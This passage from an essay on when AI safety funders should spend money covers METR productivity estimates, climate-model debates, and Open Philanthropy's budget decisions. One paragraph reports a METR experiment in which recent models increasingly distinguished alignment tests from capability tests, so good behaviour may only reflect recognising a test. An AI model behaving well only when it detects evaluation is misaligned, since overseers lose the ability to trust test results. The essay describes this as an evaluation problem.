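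Surveys are weaker evidence. In one by METR (2026), respondents said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

### What this means for safety research

None of these studies measured safety research, but some of it resembles the work METR studied, such as writing code, running experiments and testing whether a method improves a score. AI can probably speed up these parts about as much. Other parts are harder to check, such as whether an AI system is honest or whether a research question was the right one to ask. If AI does half of a project ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up only a fifth of the project that much,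 the whole project goes about 1.2 times as fast.

Safety researchers outside the companies may also gain less, because they can't use unreleased models and have far less computing power. A donor to an independent group can't assume that its staff work as fast as Anthropic's.

Still, METR's estimate helps with the earlier example of a funder who can spend everything now or wait two years. If AI doubles what later spending achieves, waiting is better when the chance of a usable later window is above 49%. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. As the speed-up rises across that range, the required chance falls from 75% to 32%. Even if safety research gained as much as the work METR measured, a funder who put the chance of a usable window at 50% could not tell from this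 evidence whether to wait.

Faster AI progress also brings AGI closer. Suppose the funder thinks that AI will double what later spending achieves and that there is a 50% chance of a usable window. She should then wait, by a small margin. If new evidence leads her to expect a threefold speed-up but only a 30% chance of a usable window, she should spend at once, even though she now expects AI to speed up later research more. Cook's Monte Carlo run drew its inputs separately, so it did not allow for evidence that changes several of them together.

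### Returns and the chance of success

Anthropic's estimates also seem to bear on how fast returns to research diminish. If ten times the labour produces twice the progress, then progress is labour raised to the power 0.30, which matches Cook's guess for safety research spending. If doubling progress takes five times the labour, the exponent is 0.43, and if it takes 40 times, the exponent is 0.19. All three exponents fall within his 90% range.

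The match is less impressive than it looks because Cotra reached her figure of ten by assuming how labour and experiments combine, so the exponent largely restates that assumption. It also describes AI capabilities research at a company with a fixed supply of computing power, while safety research may instead be short of good ideas or supervisors. The exact exponent may not matter much, though. In the savings formula, with Cook's other inputs and a median AGI date of 2040, raising the exponent from 0.19 to 0.43 lowers the recommended spending rate on research only from 5.2% to 3.9% a year.

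Better evidence would require comparing the progress that safety teams make with small and large budgets. That progress is hard to measure. Papers and test scores are easy to count, but both can rise without AGI becoming any safer.

The chance of success is even harder to check, because the usual evidence is how AI behaves in tests. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* described an experiment in which investigator agents examined 19 tests of alignment (whether an AI behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. Good behaviour in an alignment test may therefore show only that the model recognised the test.

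Warnings can also come late. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed the models it had in mid-July. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The delay did no harm here, but four months is a long time if the pace of AI research has doubled.

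### The same charge against climate models

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. The US government has used climate-economy models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck called such models "close to useless" for analysing policy. He argued that modellers chose the discount rate more or less as they liked, though it had a huge effect on the answer, and that they had almost no evidence for the equations that turned warming into economic damage. He also argued that the models provided no information about the possibility of a climate catastrophe, which he considered the most important part of the problem.

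He went further in 2017, writing that the models gave policymakers an illusion of scientific precision. He thought drawing the uncertain inputs at random would not help, because nobody knew which probability distributions to use. He preferred to ask experts directly about the chance of very bad outcomes and the emission cuts needed to avoid them.

John Weyant replied in the same journal issue that people should use the models mainly for insight into how the parts of the problem interact, such as how the timing of emission cuts affects their cost. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defended the official estimate on more practical grounds. American regulators have to weigh costs against benefits, and leaving carbon out means valuing the harm at zero, which a federal court had faulted a regulator for doing in 2008. Expert opinion would also produce a number, but outsiders would find it harder to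 inspect or improve. They wanted the government to keep the models and update them regularly as research advanced.

Later estimates support both sides. In 2021 the government's interim estimate for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $51 at a 3% discount rate, and the same models gave $76 at 2.5%. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency published new estimates of $120 at 2.5% and $190 at 2%. At a 2.5% rate, the new models raised the estimate by about 58%. The rest of the increase from $51 to $190, a factor of about 2.4, comes from lowering the rate from 3% to 2%.

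The discount rate therefore moved the estimate more than the new research did, as Pindyck would have expected. During the first Trump administration, officials had estimated roughly $1 to $7 by counting only harm within the United States and discounting at up to 7%. The 58% is still a substantial correction, although part of it comes from new projections of population, income and climate. By 2023, economists had better measurements of damage, including how death rates respond to heat in dozens of countries. The lower discount rate reflected evidence as well as values, because interest rates had fallen for decades.

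Modellers of existential risk are less likely to get such a correction. Heat does varying amounts of harm every year in many places, so economists can compare a hot summer with a mild one and a rich city with a poor one. Human extinction has no milder cases to compare. The closest parallel in climate economics is a climate catastrophe, which Pindyck said the models could not deal with, and timing models are entirely about catastrophes of that kind.

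Even the final outcome would reveal little. Suppose one researcher thinks humanity has a 25% chance of handling AGI safely and another thinks it has a 4% chance. Cook and Corlouer used these figures for an easy and a hard problem if AGI arrived immediately. The two researchers would put the chance of failure at 75% and 96%, so a failure would favour the pessimist by only about 1.3 to 1, and there might be no one left to learn from it. A success would favour the optimist by about six to one, but only after all the spending decisions had been made.

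The climate modellers also had time to rebuild their models, taking 13 years after the United States published its first official estimate of the social cost of carbon in 2010. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, safety funders will have to decide with roughly the evidence they have now.

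## What the models have changed in practice

Funders have to choose a spending rate whether or not they trust a model, and a few have publicly explained how they chose. A funder can cite a timing model in passing, use it to support a choice already made, or choose differently because of it. Only a changed choice is good evidence that the calculation mattered, and few such changes are on record.

### A fund that exists to wait

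The clearest case of a changed choice is the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which the charity Founders Pledge runs for donors who want to save now and give later. Founders Pledge acknowledges on its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page that Philip Trammell's research on patient funders inspired its own work on the subject. That work led to the report *Investing to Give* in October 2020, and the fund opened in November 2021. Trammell sits on the fund's management committee, and the fund might well not exist without his research.

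Much of the public case for the fund doesn't depend on a model, though. Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) begins with multiplying a gift by 750,000, which is what a 7% return yields over two centuries. Trammell instead bases his argument on other donors' impatience. Founders Pledge makes a similar point more briefly, arguing that governments and individuals find it easier to focus on the near term.

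The fund is small, holding $3.25 million in November 2026. Each year it makes one grant of less than 1% of its assets to keep its committee in practice, and the four grants it has announced come to about $12,000. The largest was $5,393 to METR in September 2025, partly for measuring the length of tasks AI can complete, which gives a fund designed to wait some evidence about how long it can wait. Its sister fund for acting now on catastrophic risks granted $1.67 million in 2025 alone, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025).

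In 2024 Founders Pledge hoped that the patient fund would reach $10 million within a couple of years. The fund would now reach that amount in about 2043 if it grew 7% a year and received no new donations. Some donors had already begun to reconsider patience because experts expected advanced AI sooner. Founders Pledge advised them to hedge by supporting both funds, but did not suggest how to split the money.

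### A model that set a budget for global health

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, has also used a timing model to make decisions about its donations to the charities recommended by GiveWell. GiveWell looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries.

*2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Karnofsky 2020) describes a Monte Carlo model whose inputs included the return on assets, how quickly opportunities get worse as a year's spending rises, and how fast other donors increase their giving. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, reported that a range of spending levels came out as almost equally good, which ruled out budgets outside that range. He recommended $100 million, a round number at the top of the range, because the main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, preferred to spend sooner if all else was equal.

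The following year the model had a clearer effect. Open Philanthropy raised the sum to $300 million, and Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, gives four reasons. GiveWell had found many more good opportunities, Open Philanthropy expected itself and similar donors to have more money, and it placed a higher value on saving a life than before. It had also studied more thoroughly how these factors interact, which led it to lower its bar for GiveWell's recommendations by about 20%. This meant it would fund somewhat less cost-effective grants instead of saving the money. Berger did not say how much of the extra $200 million came from the lower bar.

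By mid-2022 Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by about 40%, and it had to revise a tentative plan to give GiveWell's charities $500 million that year. A proportional cut would have left $300 million. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, explain why that rule would have been too simple. A charity that distributes bednets can use an extra $10 million almost as well as the previous $10 million, so raising the bar for cost-effectiveness slightly excludes a lot of its possible spending, which was a reason to cut GiveWell's allocation by more than 40%. But GiveWell had also found at least $600 million of very cost-effective opportunities, when Open Philanthropy had expected about $430 million, and that was a reason to cut less.

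Someone arguing in prose could identify both effects but would struggle to say which was larger. The model gave a range of $250–450 million, and Open Philanthropy committed $350 million. A more abstract version of the exercise had suggested spending 8–10% of the remaining assets each year. This is probably the best public example of a timing model helping a large funder to decide, but it has nothing to do with existential risk. (Coefficient Giving has since gone much further, announcing $1 billion for GiveWell in July 2026, as the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports.)

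### How Open Philanthropy chose its rate for existential risk

Open Philanthropy had tried to do something similar for its longtermist grants, which aim to improve the long-run future and include its grants on AI and pandemics. In early 2021, one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, was trying to estimate how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" would remove, she told forum readers in *AMA*. A funder who knew that could reject any grant today that did less good per dollar than the last dollar they would ever spend.

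When Open Philanthropy had to choose a spending rate quickly, it used a simpler method. It had paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022, after FTX failed and Open Philanthropy's own assets had shrunk. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explains how it set a new bar for grants. Staff ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months, along with some by funders connected to FTX, in tiers. They then worked out what yearly budget would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky compared that budget with the cost of funding different numbers of tiers and chose a cut-off with what he called "a heavy dose of intuition". About 55% of its recent longtermist spending would have met the new bar.

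At a 5% return, spending 8% of the starting capital each year exhausts it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% exhausts it in about 50. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, which implies that spending was then about 4% a year. That is close to the 4–6% in Tristan Cook's Monte Carlo run, but Karnofsky's calculation doesn't include an AI timeline, so the results are similar partly by chance.

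Karnofsky also thought that, in theory, a funder should estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant. He had made and seen several attempts to do this, but they had not produced "action recommendations that I believe/understand enough" to override his informal judgement. He thought the approach was not hopeless but needed far more time than anyone had given it, and his staff had grants to find and assess. Although he did not name the models he had in mind, his account is the most direct evidence available that timing models did not set the spending rate of the largest AI safety funder.

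Readers asked why a funder that took short AI timelines seriously would spread its money over decades. Karnofsky answered in March 2023 that even with a median timeline well under 20 years, Open Philanthropy might want money for a "crunch time" just before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to do. He said a 10–25% chance of longer timelines was also a reason to keep some back. He would have considered spending faster if the grants below the funding bar had looked good enough, but after looking through the ranking, he didn't think they did.

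Cook replied that this fitted his own models, which allowed for such a crunch time. At most, then, a timing model supported a choice Karnofsky had already made. Even that support is doubtful, because Karnofsky saw crunch time as a reason to save, while Cook and Corlouer's faulty fire-alarm test favoured spending more beforehand.

Two years earlier, a commenter on *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* had suggested that Open Philanthropy set its savings rate based on whether it could find good projects rather than on its timelines. Michael Dickens agreed that the best spending rate would hardly matter if a lack of projects kept spending below it. But he thought the field's capacity would grow, and that funders would then need to know what rate to aim for.

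Karnofsky's account partly confirms the commenter's view. The quality of the available grants influenced the funding bar, and timelines came up mainly when readers asked about them. But by 2023 Open Philanthropy was turning down work it would have funded a year earlier, because more good projects were competing for less money. Both its capital and the supply of projects limited its spending.

### Spending since 2022

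Cook and Corlouer advised funders to spend at least 5% of their AI safety money each year, and spending has since risen. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. One forum reader counted about $235 million in longtermist grants from Open Philanthropy in the 18 months to the end of 2022. That is also about $157 million a year, but that total includes grants for pandemics and community building as well as AI.

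Whether the new level matches the models' recommended spending rate depends on how much capital counts as AI safety money, which Coefficient Giving's letter does not state. Technical grants rose from about 1% to 4% of capital a year if we use the $4 billion that Cook assumed, or from about 2% to 8% if we use the $1.9 billion that remained after FTX's collapse. Grants for AI policy and for training people would add to these percentages.

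The rise does not show that the models had any influence. Berger gives other reasons for it in the letter. By early 2025, better AI systems had made it easier to run useful safety experiments, and the main shortage had shifted from promising research directions to money and people. Coefficient Giving responded with a large call for proposals and a faster approval process. Good Ventures, its largest donor, also wants to give more quickly. More money is also available, judging by the headline of Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

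Berger also writes that people with short timelines have predicted recent progress much better than he did, and that his organisation is preparing for the possibility that they are right. That should push spending in the direction the models recommend. But people concluded that short timelines call for faster spending long before anyone modelled it formally, so a funder who acts on that conclusion need not have seen a model. The timing doesn't suggest that the models influenced spending either. Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants only months after Cook and Corlouer's post appeared, and the largest increase in spending came three years after the post.

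Berger's first reason is that the returns to research spending improved because AI improved. Their model can't represent this because it keeps those returns fixed over time. A funder who had followed the model's schedule from 2022 would not have had this reason to speed up in 2025.

### How people argue about timing now

Ord had earlier expressed hopes for quantitative models, but he did not use one when he returned to the question of timing in March 2026. *Broad Timelines* gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% range from three years to a century. Ord argues that people should plan for that whole range instead of picking a date. He thinks governments should prepare more for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results.

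Ord's only calculation is about writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By the same reasoning, a project that takes 12 years keeps half its value on his forecast, so it is still better than a quick project if it would otherwise do more than twice as much good.

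Ord qualifies his advice by noting that safety and governance work will probably attract more people later, which makes an hour of direct work worth more now. He says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late, but he doesn't say when. Owen Cotton-Barratt's formulas include a term for this comparison, so a reader could use them to work out how crowded the field would have to become before quick direct work was better. The omission doesn't make Ord's advice wrong, but it leaves readers to guess a threshold that two lines of algebra would have made explicit.

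Other writers combine general considerations with rough calculations. The forum post *Contra MacAskill on saving money* argues against saving money for a period of very rapid AI progress. New organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors learn by giving and seeing what works, so money that arrives all at once can't make up for the lost time. This is close to Ord's earlier argument from serial depth.

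In the discussion under *$1 billion is not enough*, a post urging the OpenAI Foundation to give faster, one participant supposed that a $150 billion endowment grows a hundredfold in six years. Giving away $20 billion a year would then use only about 13% of the eventual fortune. The participant didn't specify when in the year the gifts are made, which affects the result. Six annual gifts would reduce the final sum by about 11% if made at the end of each year, but by about 25% if made at the start, because each gift would miss an additional year in which the fund more than doubles. The participant's conclusion holds in both cases, since most of the fortune remains.

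Formal work on timing continues, as in Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. But these discussions of when to give money or time rely on calculations that fit in a sentence. Even Cook discussed careers in prose, writing that he had fairly short timelines and thought fewer people should start PhDs.

### Why the record is thin

Shortages of staff and projects explain part of it. Berger wrote in 2026 that expanding existing grants and helping to start new organisations compete for scarce grantmaker time, so Coefficient Giving's AI spending might not rise much that year. He added that many of its best grants were possible only because staff had first recruited a founder. Knowing the ideal budget doesn't help a funder much if she first has to find someone to run the project. But this explanation fits 2023 and 2025 less well, since money was clearly short in both years.

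The models' inputs also change. Open Philanthropy reported that within a couple of years its assets had fallen by half and then recovered half the loss. A fixed budget that began at 4% of its assets would have risen to 8% and then fallen to 5.3%. That is a good reason to ignore an old schedule, but a funder could still have entered new numbers in Cook and Corlouer's notebook.

The notebook was hard to rely on because it had many inputs and Trammell had found mistakes in it. Cook hoped to write a follow-up that included Trammell's corrections and assumed less money and shorter timelines, but he does not seem to have published it. In later comments he still refers readers to the original, with a warning about the error. By then he was also advising faster giving for the simpler reason that money will probably be useless after AGI.

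Open Philanthropy's own staff built the global health model with help from GiveWell, which had estimates of how much good a dollar does. The timing models of existential-risk research seem to have lacked these advantages. When a reader asked Karnofsky how far the bar for longtermist grants had risen, he said he had no good answer. His staff had only ranked such grants, in large part because they were hard to quantify. Berger's letter describes another obstacle, the large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety work and a plan for funding that work. Several of the researchers best placed to close that gap left in 2025.

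A funder may also lose little by ignoring a model. In the 2020 exercise, many budgets were almost equally good, and several of Cook and Corlouer's schedules improved on a flat 4% by less than 15%. If that is right, a grantmaker may do more good by spending a month finding one excellent project than by spending it refining the schedule.

Informal influence is harder to assess. Max Daniel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk grants, sits on the Patient Philanthropy Fund's committee with Trammell, so people at the largest funder could easily have heard the case for saving. But someone might not remember whether they got an idea such as keeping money for crunch time from a model, a conversation or common sense.

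The lack of a public record therefore counts against some kinds of influence more than others. Open Philanthropy said three years in a row that it had used a model to help set its global health budget, so it would probably have said so if it had used one to set its AI budget. If a funder who used a model would mention it three times out of four, silence is four times as likely from a funder who didn't use one. Karnofsky also went further than silence and explained why he had relied on other methods. For funders who publish nothing about their spending rates, or for an idea picked up in conversation, silence is about equally likely either way, so it is hardly evidence. Disuse also doesn't show that a model was wrong, since Karnofsky's complaint was partly that he did not understand the recommendations well enough to act on them.
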